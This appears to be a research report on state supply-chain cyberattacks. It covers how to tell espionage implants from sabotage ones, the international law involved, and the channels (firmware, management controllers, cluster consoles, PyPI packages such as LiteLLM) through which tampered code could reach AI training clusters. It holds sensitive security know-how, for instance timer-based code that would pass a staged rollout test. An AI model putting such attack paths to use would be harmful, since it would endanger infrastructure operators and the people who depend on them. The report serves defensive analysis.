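ManageEngine discovered the AOMEI attack in about two months, much faster than FireEye or Kaspersky found the earlier espionage cases. But the Notepad++ attack took at least six months to discover, and in 2023 security companies had exposed the 3CX attack in under four weeks. The Stryker attack became obvious within hours because the intruder erased devices, so it isn't evidence of whether detection has improved.

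There is some reason to think detection has improved. Behaviour monitoring produced the first useful alerts at both 3CX and AOMEI, whereas FireEye had to take apart a whole product to find SUNBURST. Security products that record what each program did also let investigators study an attack after the malware is gone. But attackers have adapted too, as the brief tampering at AOMEI showed.

Recent attacks look easier to find because any that stay hidden longer are not yet public. An attack that began in April 2026 and was public by early December stayed hidden for at most eight months. One that began the same month and stayed hidden as long as SolarWinds did would not be discovered until January 2027.

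## Can an implant show whether its owner meant to spy or to sabotage?

An implant's code alone rarely shows whether its owner meant to spy or to sabotage, because both require much the same access. The choice of victims and what the intruders did once inside are usually better evidence.

### Why the same access serves both

A backdoor that can copy files and run programs can also run a wiper. Even malware that can only collect information gives the victim little reassurance. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that its owner could reuse the flaw that let it in to deliver something destructive, at least until the victim finds and fixes that flaw.

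Sabotage also begins with work that looks like spying, because the attackers have to map the network, learn how its owners run it and secure a way back in. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, note that the makers of Stuxnet seem to have used espionage malware against Iranian targets before they wrote the code that damaged the centrifuges. There is also some evidence that the hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 had first broken in to spy. If so, a defender who caught them early and called them spies would have been right until they turned to sabotage.

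### Testing the evidence on three cases

An implant's payload, the part that carries out the spying or sabotage, is good evidence of its owner's intent if it has only one plausible use. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), a think-tank study, lists several signs of disruptive intent, including code tailored to industrial equipment and a way to activate many copies at once. It also lists a modular design that makes it easy to add a wiping function, but this is weaker evidence because many spying tools are modular too.

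The choice of target is most useful for telling spying from sabotage when the victim has few secrets. A water company has much less to steal than a foreign ministry, which holds documents that any intelligence service would want. The purpose of an implant in a telephone company is harder to judge, since a spy would want the call records and a saboteur would want to cut service.

Timing is less reliable. Buchanan and Cunningham say that serious preparation probably starts months or years before a crisis, though a break-in just before or during one may suggest that the intruders want to influence it. The intruders' behavior after breaking in is often the best evidence, because spies with a year's access to valuable files will normally take some.

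By these tests, SolarWinds was espionage. US agencies called it "an intelligence gathering effort" in a January 2021 statement quoted by the University of Virginia School of Law. The attackers could have disrupted thousands of systems, but they concentrated on about 100 organisations, many with information worth stealing, and there are no public reports that they destroyed anything. Some senators, including Dick Durbin, called the attack close to an act of war, but that description fits what the access allowed more than what the attackers did.

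Even a careful defender who found the M.E.Doc backdoor on 26 June 2017, the day before the wiper went out, would probably have concluded that the attackers were spies. The backdoor had been collecting information for weeks from software full of financial data, and the best clue to sabotage, the XData ransomware, was hard to connect with M.E.Doc. But the attackers could also have used that information to plan the wiper attack.

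iLOBleed had a plainly destructive payload, but if its owners were covering their tracks, as Amnpardaz thought, they could have been spies who had finished their work. The repeated wiping makes sabotage more likely, because a single wipe would have removed most of the evidence on the disks. The value of the data is no help, since the victims are unnamed.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory issued with the NSA and FBI in early 2024, describes break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some in Guam. The agencies had high confidence that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining access in peacetime so that it could do damage later.

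The group left little malware to examine because it mostly used stolen logins and the victims' own administration tools, so the agencies relied on its choice of targets and its behaviour to judge its intent. After stealing logins, the intruders explored the network but otherwise did little, and investigators did not see them take other data. They returned to keep their logins current. At one victim, they probably copied the password database from three servers over four years. In some networks they could reach the controls of physical equipment, and the agencies warned that this access could let them interfere with server-room cooling.

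This is strong evidence of pre-positioning, though confidence in that judgement grew over time. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that in May 2023 Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group wanted the ability to disrupt communications.

Salt Typhoon, another group linked to China, broke into American telephone companies and took large amounts of detailed information, reportedly including data from Donald Trump's phone. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) classifies that campaign and SolarWinds as espionage, and Volt Typhoon as preparation for a possible conflict.

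However, some of Volt Typhoon's victims did have secrets. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the security team Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including defence contractors, government bodies and universities. The group may therefore be spying on some victims while preparing to disrupt others. It has also repeatedly attacked central management platforms such as N-able's N-central, which could give it access to many machines at once.

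China denies such accusations. In August 2026, after the United States seized internet domains that it linked to another alleged Chinese state group, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the American statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson also accused the NSA of pre-positioning in China's National Time Service Center. If true, that would be serious by the target test, because a time service probably holds few secrets but many other systems depend on it.

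Gaining access to a network in advance does not show that a government has decided to attack it. Lonergan and Poznansky note that the United States accused Russia in 2018 of entering its energy, water and aviation networks, but Russia does not appear to have used that access, even after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Kello's *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace* (2017), American hackers entered Iran's air defence, transport and financial networks in case nuclear talks failed.

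| Evidence | SolarWinds | M.E.Doc | iLOBleed | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | General backdoor | General backdoor, then a wiper | Repeated disk wiping | Very little malware |
| Targets | Government agencies and technology firms, among others | Businesses in Ukraine | Unnamed Iranian organisations | Mostly infrastructure |
| Data worth stealing | A lot | Some | Unknown | Little at many victims |
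| Timing | No clear link to a crisis | During Russia's conflict with Ukraine | Unclear | Years before any conflict |
| Use of time | Explored chosen networks and took data | Collected information, then destroyed data | Hid, then erased | Kept access current |
| Likely purpose | Espionage | Sabotage | Probably sabotage | Probably pre-positioning |

### The cybersecurity dilemma

The political scientist Ben Buchanan argues that uncertainty about intent can create conflict between states that don't want it. Buchanan, in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, builds the argument in three steps:

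1. A government that might one day want to attack a network has to break in well beforehand, even if it only wants a contingency plan.
2. Governments also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. For example, the NSA entered computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned about their tools and future targets.
3. The victim can't be sure which kind of intrusion it has found, and either could turn into an attack. The wipers that hit Saudi Aramco and Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would.

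Each side therefore has reasons to break in early and to fear the worst when it finds the other side doing the same.

One reply is that governments rarely react this way. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber operations from 2000 to 2016 found few aggressive attacks and little retaliation. But such evidence comes from everyday competition and does not cover military crises, according to an Atlantic Council publication. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since developing these capabilities. The data are reassuring about peacetime but are weak evidence about a crisis, which is the situation that worries Buchanan most.

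Buchanan and Cunningham describe two reasons leaders might hold back even in a crisis. Leaders may think they can absorb the damage from a cyberattack, or they may take the threat seriously but have stronger reasons to avoid war. Buchanan and Cunningham still conclude that nobody can dismiss the risk of escalation. Healey and Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the effect depends on geopolitical conditions, so the same implant might cause a diplomatic protest in one year and a military response in another.

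Other scholars, including Rovner, Warner and Lindsay in *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, have debated whether cyber conflict is mainly a contest between intelligence services. If it is, most intrusions are routine spying and call for better security rather than retaliation. This view fits SolarWinds much better than NotPetya.

Kello objects that Buchanan pays too little attention to hackers who don't work for states. In 1998, Pentagon officials at first blamed Iraq for an intrusion into military logistics systems, but the intruders were teenagers. A defender who assumes the worst can be wrong about who the intruder is as well as what they want.

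Defenders securing a network can sensibly assume that an implant is meant for sabotage, because they have to remove it whatever its purpose, and treating a spy as a saboteur does little harm at that stage. The same assumption is dangerous when deciding whether to retaliate, because retaliating against a spy as if they were about to attack could start a conflict that both sides wanted to avoid.

### Spying, damage and the law

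Interface reports that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, agreed that customary law does not prohibit espionage in itself. The method of spying can still be unlawful. According to the manual, an agent who enters another country and installs malware from a USB stick violates that country's sovereignty. The law is less settled when the same malware arrives from abroad in a tampered update.

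States disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule they can break or only a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on using force. Britain has held the second view since 2018. *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* explains that view and argues against it. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may violate French sovereignty. France could therefore consider a dormant implant unlawful while Britain considers it lawful.

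The same disagreement arose over SolarWinds. The United States imposed sanctions but did not call the operation illegal, and *Not Illegal* argues that it probably wasn't. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the lawyer Michael Schmitt suggested that the operation might have violated sovereignty by damaging the integrity of victims' systems. Other critics objected to the operation's breadth. Just Security's *SolarWinds as a Constitutive Moment* quotes Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA, who thought the indiscriminate targeting went beyond recent espionage. Chris Inglis, a former NSA deputy director, thought the operation violated the principles of proportionality and necessity.

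Destructive attacks are easier to condemn than spying, but Hurel and Mott (2025) point out in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* that governments have not agreed when such an attack becomes a use of force. This matters because the UN Charter prohibits uses of force, and a sufficiently serious one gives the victim a right to defend itself with force.

UN member states have also agreed on voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its operation. A dormant implant arguably does neither. Interface also notes that each country decides what counts as critical infrastructure, sometimes in secret. An attacker might therefore not know whether an AI cluster qualifies.

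Under another UN norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of supply chains. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of experts, went further in 2018 and proposed that states should not tamper with products during development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. A state could argue that this condition allows tampering with a few machines, but an attack like SolarWinds would be much harder to justify, even if the attackers only wanted to spy.

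Interface proposes that governments treat pre-positioning in civilian infrastructure as irresponsible and respond firmly to it. Its examples include malware in Russia's power grid and the intrusions into American infrastructure. The proposal would spare victims from having to prove a plan to attack, but it will have little force while major powers continue pre-positioning themselves.

### A dormant implant in an AI cluster

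If a state found a dormant implant in the management controllers of its largest AI cluster, it could infer little about the intruder's purpose from the choice of target. The cluster holds both secrets worth stealing, such as the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), and machines that a rival might want to disable, so the state would need more specific evidence.

| Evidence | If the owner meant to spy | If the owner meant to sabotage | What the finder could check |
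|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | Reads memory or disks and sends data out | Erases disks, blocks restarts or misuses power controls | The code, copied directly from the chip |
| Trigger | Separate instructions for each machine | A date or signal that activates many machines together | Timers and shared triggers, on an isolated test server |
| Location | A few servers with access to models or passwords | Most servers, or a few that the rest depend on | Servers throughout the cluster, and unused spares |
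| Traffic | Past transfers of data | Brief check-ins, or none | Records from separate network equipment |
| Past activity | More activity when a new model is finished | Small tests, such as unexplained restarts | Training schedules, and failure rates on infected and clean servers |
| Other victims | Other organisations with AI secrets | Perhaps the cluster's power or cooling suppliers | Reports from vendors and other owners |

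Several of these clues are ambiguous. A tampered firmware update would reach every server whatever the attacker wanted, so finding an implant on all of them doesn't necessarily mean sabotage. Finding it on spares that had never been connected to the cluster would point to the supplier. A silent implant is also hard to interpret, since a spy may already have taken what they wanted or may be keeping it as a backup. Acton warns that in a crisis people may blame an ordinary malfunction on an attack, so the finder should compare failure rates before treating a few crashes as the attacker's tests of the implant.

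Suppose the finder thinks spying and sabotage are equally likely, then discovers that the implant can wipe disks. If, to use invented figures, 60% of sabotage implants and 20% of spying implants had this function, the probability of sabotage would rise from 50% to 75%. Too few implants are public for anyone to estimate the real percentages well. Even if the 75% were reliable, the finder would not know whether an attack was imminent or only a contingency plan.

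A state that finds an implant should protect the cluster before trying to work out what the implant's owner intended. Visible repairs could prompt a saboteur to act before losing access. It would be safer to first look for timers, which would keep running on an isolated controller, and prepare to cut the controllers off. The state should also keep some infected servers for study, disconnected from everything else. Working out what the malware can do may take longer than leaders have in a crisis, so they may have to decide how to respond before the analysis is finished.

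## Which of these channels lead into an AI cluster?

At least six kinds of channel bring outside code or commands into a large training cluster. The operator usually controls them more tightly than Ukrainian firms controlled M.E.Doc, because most suppliers publish an update and leave the operator to download and install it. The main exceptions are packages from public software libraries, which can arrive within minutes of release, and support engineers who log in to the machines.

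| Layer | Who supplies updates | Who decides when to install | Can the supplier reach the machine directly? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator drivers and firmware | The chip maker, sometimes through the server maker | The operator | Not normally | SolarWinds |
| Network adapters and switches | The network vendor, often NVIDIA | The operator | Not normally | Cisco firewalls |
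| Management controllers | The server maker | The operator | Not normally | iLOBleed |
| Cluster-management software | NVIDIA or another vendor, and open-source projects | The operator | Only if the operator allows it | Kaseya and Stryker |
| Open-source packages | Companies and volunteers, through public libraries | The operator, or an automated system that takes the newest version | No, but new code can arrive automatically | X_TRADER and 3CX |
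| Vendor support sessions | The vendor's engineers | The operator, who grants access | Yes, while the access lasts | ConnectWise's Cloud Backup (October 2026) |

### From the chips to the console

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 accelerator chips, is a useful example because the company publishes instructions for updating it. For the rack's switches, NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* tells operators to compare the installed versions with the new ones, do a trial run, and then install the firmware in a fixed order, restarting the switches after each component. Server makers that sell these racks download the firmware from a partner website, where NVIDIA offers several versions and marks one as recommended.

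An intruder in a chip maker's build system could, like the SolarWinds attackers, get malicious code into a file with a genuine signature. The trial run would not catch the code, because it only confirms that the update would install the expected version. But the SolarWinds attackers needed infected servers to contact them over the internet, and a cluster's operator can block such connections. They could also wait for customers to update. A saboteur with a deadline could not count on a particular cluster having the tampered version in time, because firmware updates often require a restart and operators have good reason not to interrupt a long training run.

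Network and power equipment add more firmware to protect. NVIDIA's BlueField network cards have their own management controllers, so a server with such a card has at least two. NVIDIA (2026) documents the firmware updates for the cards' controllers separately, and also gives operators a separate procedure for updating the shelves that supply the rack with power. The implants in Cisco firewalls are the nearest precedent for the network layer, but those firewalls faced the internet and the attackers broke into them directly. A cluster's internal switches are harder to reach. They are still an attractive target for sabotage, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and the run stops if they can't.

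Firmware for the main board's management controller usually comes from the server maker, which may have built it on AMI's code. Cisco, for example, supplies an upgrade script for one of its servers that works independently of the server's operating system. The iLOBleed implant showed what malware at this level can do, but it was hidden in an older generation of controllers. NVIDIA's parts list for the GB200 rack includes a root of trust alongside the switches' controllers. The root of trust should reject firmware without a valid signature, so an attacker would need either a flaw in the signature check or access to the vendor's signing process.

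The console gives an intruder the most immediate control. NVIDIA Mission Control, which is software for running clusters, handles firmware updates, power management and leak detection, and connects to the building's management system, according to NVIDIA's manual (2025). Someone who took over the console might be able to affect the power or cooling as well as the computers, depending on how the operator had connected them. In the part of Mission Control that repairs faulty hardware, NVIDIA lets administrators perform any action. An intruder with the administrator role would be in much the same position as the intruder at Stryker.

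Kaseya is a weaker comparison, because each VSA server could manage many unrelated businesses, whereas a cluster's console normally serves one operator. A flaw in the console software would affect every operator that used it, but the attacker would still have to reach each console. An attack through tampered updates would be slow, because operators don't upgrade the software casually. Moving from version 1.2 to 2.0 requires what NVIDIA calls a "destructive upgrade", in which the operator backs up the data and rebuilds the system.

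*When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Pleasants, 2026) argues that an intruder could also misuse the scheduler, the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines, and that the damage would look like an engineering fault. This is plausible, but Pleasants reasons from Russian attacks on Ukraine's power grid and cites no real attack on a cluster.

Vendor support is the hardest channel to assess. NVIDIA "highly" recommends that customers use its services team to install Mission Control on NVL72 racks. The engineers presumably need extensive access during installation, but whether they keep it depends on contracts that are rarely public. The October 2026 attack through ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service shows the danger of standing access to customers' systems. A cluster operator can avoid much of that risk by granting access one session at a time.

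### Identical machines, slow updates

Clusters are unusually uniform, even across companies. NVIDIA announced that HPE would offer Mission Control with its own versions of the racks, and that Dell's servers would also work with it. Operators who follow NVIDIA's recommendation will tend to install the same firmware version. A single tampered file could therefore work on many clusters owned by competing companies, without the attacker having to adapt it to dozens of models as they would for an office network.

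Operators can offset some of this by keeping approved software on their own network and installing everything from there. This would defeat an attack like the one on AOMEI, where the malicious settings were online for minutes at a time, unless the operator downloaded an update during those minutes. Operators can also install an update on a few machines first. If an operator ran new firmware on 1% of its servers for two weeks, code that damaged servers immediately would damage only that 1%, but code set to run after three months would pass the test and reach the rest of the cluster.

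The local store is also a channel. An intruder who altered its files could reach every machine in the cluster and none outside it, which would suit a saboteur who wanted to avoid harming others. The intruder would have to get around the signature checks, but many operators build and sign some of their own software, which may make this easier.

AI companies publish little about how long they test updates or how they separate their networks, so it is hard to tell how much these practices protect them. Vendors' instructions show what a careful operator can do, but a company in a hurry may do less.

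### NVIDIA's attack on its own equipment

NVIDIA researchers Tereshkin and Zabrocki examined the management controller in one of NVIDIA's own products and found that some of its flaws, in code from AMI, could be exploited remotely. They presented the work at the hacking conference DEF CON in *Breaking BMC* (2023). Their findings are direct evidence that equipment from the main supplier of AI chips had the same weaknesses as ordinary servers.

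The team also got from the controller into the server's operating system without a password for it. Moore, whose team audited controllers in 2026, found this step hard. It was easier on the test server because its disk was unencrypted and the check on its startup software was switched off. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which fixed them and coordinated updates with its other customers. The research shows what a skilled team could do to one machine in 2023, but not how many clusters had the flaws or whether an intruder could have reached their controllers.

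### Tampered AI packages

Attackers have repeatedly compromised packages that AI developers use, though no such attack is publicly known to have damaged a training cluster. Many of these packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository for Python, the main programming language in AI. Programs that depend on a package may download it automatically. In 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, and PyPI published an analysis. Attacks in 2026 involved packages closer to the work of AI companies.

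The best-measured attack was on LiteLLM, a program that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions that stole passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked the files. Daniel Hnyk, whose analysis Willison (2026) summarised, found 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a similar period of about 40 minutes. The longer period in PyPI's report is more than enough to explain its higher count, but it is unclear why the accounts disagree about how long the files were online.

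Neither figure is a count of infected computers, because an automated system may download the same package many times a day. PyPI estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had no version restriction that would have excluded the malicious releases.

LiteLLM traced the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner it used to check its own software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates Trivy's compromise to 19 March and links both attacks to a group called TeamPCP. As with X_TRADER and 3CX, the attackers used one tampered program to tamper with another. But only 97 people downloaded X_TRADER, whereas LiteLLM was so popular that its malicious versions immediately had a large audience, and somebody reported them to PyPI after 79 minutes.

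SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates that the attackers potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. It found that 95% of them were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, during a five-day campaign. If so, only about 125 organisations were first exposed through LiteLLM itself, far fewer than the download figures suggest. Even 125 may overstate the number of actual thefts, because SOCRadar is describing possible exposure and sells security services.

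According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), people noticed the malware because a bug in it made computers crash. A better-written version might have gone unnoticed for longer. The malware also looked for credentials for Kubernetes, a program many clusters use to run work across their machines, so a developer's infected computer could have given the attackers a way into a cluster's management software.

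LiteLLM was attacked again in October. This attack was closer to SolarWinds because, in LiteLLM's words, the company's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version. Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that staff had accidentally published a key in May and then failed to revoke it. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 43 minutes, and a ready-to-run copy stayed available elsewhere for almost an hour longer. Customers with the private enterprise version were unaffected. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the intruders mainly looked for credentials that would let them use AI companies' models, which suggests their aim was theft rather than sabotage.

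Three other cases in 2026 show how varied the targets were:

- PyTorch Lightning, which developers use to train models. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) identified two malicious versions, both published on 30 April.
- The Python package of the French AI company Mistral, one of more than 170 packages that attackers compromised in May.
- Microsoft's Agent Framework, for building AI agents. According to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, attackers published two versions in about half an hour. They stole credentials for cloud services and software build systems, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026).

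Lightning matters most for clusters, because it runs as part of the training job. LiteLLM and the Agent Framework mostly run where people use finished models, so the main danger they pose to a training cluster is stolen credentials.

The May campaign also reached OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attackers compromised two employees' devices and took credentials from the company's code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence that the attackers had compromised its production systems or altered its software. OpenAI still replaced the certificates that identify its Mac applications as genuine, and told users to update the applications by 12 June. A tampered package therefore reached computers inside a leading AI company, but there is no sign that the attackers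 went on to reach a cluster.

Attackers have also used updates to reach servers that run Linux, as AI clusters do. *Hackers Poison cPGuard Updates, Compromising Nearly 3,000 Servers* (eSecurity Planet, November 2026) reported an attack through updates to cPGuard, a security program for Linux servers.

### Who else would receive the tampered code

Collateral damage depends on which layer the attacker chooses. Firmware for a GB200 rack goes only to owners of that rack, who are mostly AI companies, cloud providers and research centres. A general driver for NVIDIA's chips goes to many more users, including hospitals that analyse medical images and universities that use the chips for research. A destructive driver could therefore interrupt patient care in countries that had no part in the dispute.

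Controller software is used even more widely. The Record's *Two new vulnerabilities found in baseboard software* notes that AMI's product underpins cloud computing. A tampered update to AMI's shared code could therefore reach customers with no AI hardware, but server makers take time to pass on AMI's updates, which would give someone a chance to notice the problem first.

Compromised open-source packages spread furthest beyond the intended target. After the March attack on LiteLLM, the Turkish technical university METU warned its users in *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). The notice repeated LiteLLM's assurance that its official ready-to-run version was safe because it used fixed versions of its components. Universities often have less control than AI companies over what their researchers install, so an attack on a training library could miss a company's cluster and still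 infect many students' computers.

Even code that only damaged large groups of accelerator chips would hit clouds in allied countries. Those clouds may rent computing power to hospitals and public services, and the code could not detect which customers depended on a particular machine. Taking over one operator's console would avoid most of this harm, but that operator's own customers would still be affected.

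### Chinese parts in American clusters

American clusters are exposed to rivals too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the security research company Gladstone AI, warns that the United States relies on Chinese manufacturers for important data-centre components, including transformers, generators, backup power supplies and copper cables. It concludes that China could tamper with some of these parts for spying or sabotage, or quietly delay their delivery. The report is based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former intelligence officers and data-centre builders.

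A copper cable contains no software to tamper with, so the main risk is that China might stop supplying it. A power system with a programmable controller could carry malicious code. Harris and Harris also say that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained back-door electronics, but they cite a news report rather than a technical examination, so the tampering is harder to establish than the dependence on Chinese manufacturing.

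Harris and Harris emphasize management controllers, and report that ASPEED makes 70% of the world's controller chips, including those in NVIDIA's DGX servers. ASPEED is Taiwanese, so this is evidence of heavy dependence on one supplier rather than on China. They reasonably expect Chinese intelligence to target the company, but give no public evidence of a successful attack. Other companies write much of the firmware that runs on these chips, so an intruder at ASPEED would not automatically control every server that uses them.

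Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from unnamed interviewees, and they redacted the details of many attacks, so outsiders can't check it. But their broader warning doesn't depend on those details. If Washington used a vendor's updates to sabotage Chinese clusters, Beijing could try something similar through the parts it supplies. Neither side could easily replace the other's suppliers. Harris and Harris estimate that moving production to the United States or its allies would take years.

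### Protecting frontier clusters

The most demanding proposals start from a 2024 RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights. Its highest standard, Security Level 5 (SL5), is for systems that would be top-priority targets for the most capable states. According to Harris and Harris, its requirements include a completely isolated network for the weights, regular inspections of devices, and hardware that blocks most communication. Operators would also use formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check that key components behave as designed.

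Isolation would make spying much harder, because an implant could not easily send out what it found. It would also block an outside attacker's commands. But operators would still need to bring in updates, and these could carry sabotage code that runs on a timer and needs no outside commands. Harris and Harris point out that RAND's levels address the theft of weights and not attacks meant to disable the cluster. A company could therefore meet the standard and remain exposed to sabotage through a supplier.

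The measures would also be slow to introduce. One expert told Harris and Harris that even SL4, the level below, would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Other specialists agreed. Harris and Harris recommend testing designs on a single chip or a group of eight before building anything larger.

They propose a simple, American-made replacement for ASPEED's chips that outsiders could easily audit, and they want suppliers to disclose where their controller chips come from. They also recommend using several suppliers, including for firmware. This would stop one flaw from affecting every server, but losing half the servers in a training run might still stop the other half, and an operator with two suppliers has two build systems that could be compromised.

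Harris and Harris would expand the lists of software libraries approved for military systems to include those that AI companies use. Reviewers would have to work quickly, because AI software changes often and a slow review would leave companies choosing between old versions with known flaws and new ones that weren't approved. But a quick review might miss well-hidden malicious code, so the lists would probably help more against carelessly written packages than against a state that had compromised a vendor.

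Simpler measures would stop many of the known attacks. PyPI recommends locking each package to a version whose hash the developer has recorded, and ignoring any release less than three days old. Either measure would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within hours. Operators who use the three-day delay need an exception for urgent security fixes.

For the hardware, NVIDIA advises operators to isolate and patch controllers, record changes to their firmware and settings, and ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware. Pleasants wants the US military to verify the firmware of accelerators before using them. Verification would catch an implant added in transit, but probably not one in the vendor's official firmware.

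Operators can also limit the damage one account can do. Mission Control lets them cap the number of machines that a single user action affects. With a cap of 50, for example, an intruder would need 200 actions to restart 10,000 servers, which would give staff more time to notice. An intruder with full administrator rights might remove the cap, so changes to it should need a second person's approval.

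Approval rules work only if companies keep following them when busy. LiteLLM normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in its office, but relaxed the rule a few days before the October attack to publish releases more often. The intruder then used one stolen identity to request the malicious release and another to approve it. Wang notes that the intruder had an owner's access and could have removed the rule anyway.

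## How far do Western vendors' updates reach into China's AI computing?

American chips probably provide about two-thirds of the AI computing power that Chinese companies use, so American code runs on most of it. But more than half of those chips, measured by computing power, are in rented data centres outside China. For the rest, the Chinese operator probably decides when to install an update, so an intruder in an American vendor's update channel could not be sure of reaching a particular cluster.

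### Where the computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from every source. To compare different chips, it counts in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of NVIDIA's H100, a powerful chip for training AI models.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share of total | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought legally | 460,000 | 16% | 395,000 to 570,000 |
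| Smuggled chips, mostly NVIDIA's | 452,000 | 16% | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers | 904,000 | 32% | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The total is about 2.8 million. A second ChinaTalk writer independently reached almost the same number by working from the needs of Chinese AI models instead. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the total is right to within a factor of ten.

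Foreign chips provide about half of the AI computing power inside China. The share would be 42% at the low end of ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggled chips and 67% at the high end. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power from Chinese chips.

Epoch AI, a research group, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, much lower than ChinaTalk's one-eighth. The figures are compatible because Epoch AI counts only what Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled chips.

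The mix of AI chips sold in China is changing quickly. NVIDIA said in 2025 that its share of the market had fallen from 95% in 2022 to zero, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). But TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reported that NVIDIA still had the largest share in the first half of 2026, based on findings by the market-research firm IDC.

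| Supplier | Share of AI chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 34% (678,000 chips) |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000 chips) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |

NVIDIA's figure of zero and IDC's figure of 34% cover different periods, and the United States eased its export rules in between. IDC also did not break its figure down by product or say whether it covers NVIDIA's most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

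Chip counts can also be misleading, because some chips are much weaker than others. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, which NVIDIA designed to comply with American export limits, but together these have the computing power of only about 224,000 H100s.

American code is disappearing from Chinese clusters more slowly than NVIDIA's falling share of sales suggests, because chips from earlier years stay in use and the most demanding work still depends on NVIDIA. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese suppliers held more than half the market by July but were still behind in training the most advanced models.

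### Whose code runs on it

The evidence about who makes the chips in Chinese clusters is good, but there is much less about who supplies the other code, so most of the entries below are inferences from who makes the hardware.

| Layer | NVIDIA chips in China | Huawei and other Chinese chips | Capacity rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and chip firmware | NVIDIA (documented) | The chip's maker (inferred) | Mostly NVIDIA (inferred) |
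| Boot firmware | The server maker (inferred) | Huawei or another server maker (inferred) | The server maker (inferred) |
| Management-controller code | The server maker, sometimes building on AMI's code or OpenBMC (documented for some Chinese brands, inferred for AI clusters) | Huawei or another server maker (inferred) | The server maker (inferred) |
| Networking | NVIDIA or a Chinese vendor (inferred) | Huawei or another Chinese vendor (inferred) | NVIDIA or another Western vendor (inferred) |
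| Operating system | A version of Linux (inferred) | A version of Linux, perhaps a Chinese one (inferred) | Linux, chosen by the operator or the customer (inferred) |
| Who decides when to install | The Chinese operator (inferred) | The Chinese operator (inferred) | The foreign operator (inferred) |

**NVIDIA chips in China.** Chinese companies that buy NVIDIA's chips are paying partly for its software. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) describes the H200, a successor to the H100, as especially useful for training when combined with that software.

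Chinese-branded servers can run American code. SecurityWeek listed Inspur, Lenovo and Huawei among the companies with AMI's controllers in some of their products, and Moore found that H3C builds on OpenBMC. But AMI's code reaches customers only through the server maker's firmware, so an intruder at AMI would first have to get malicious code past a Chinese company.

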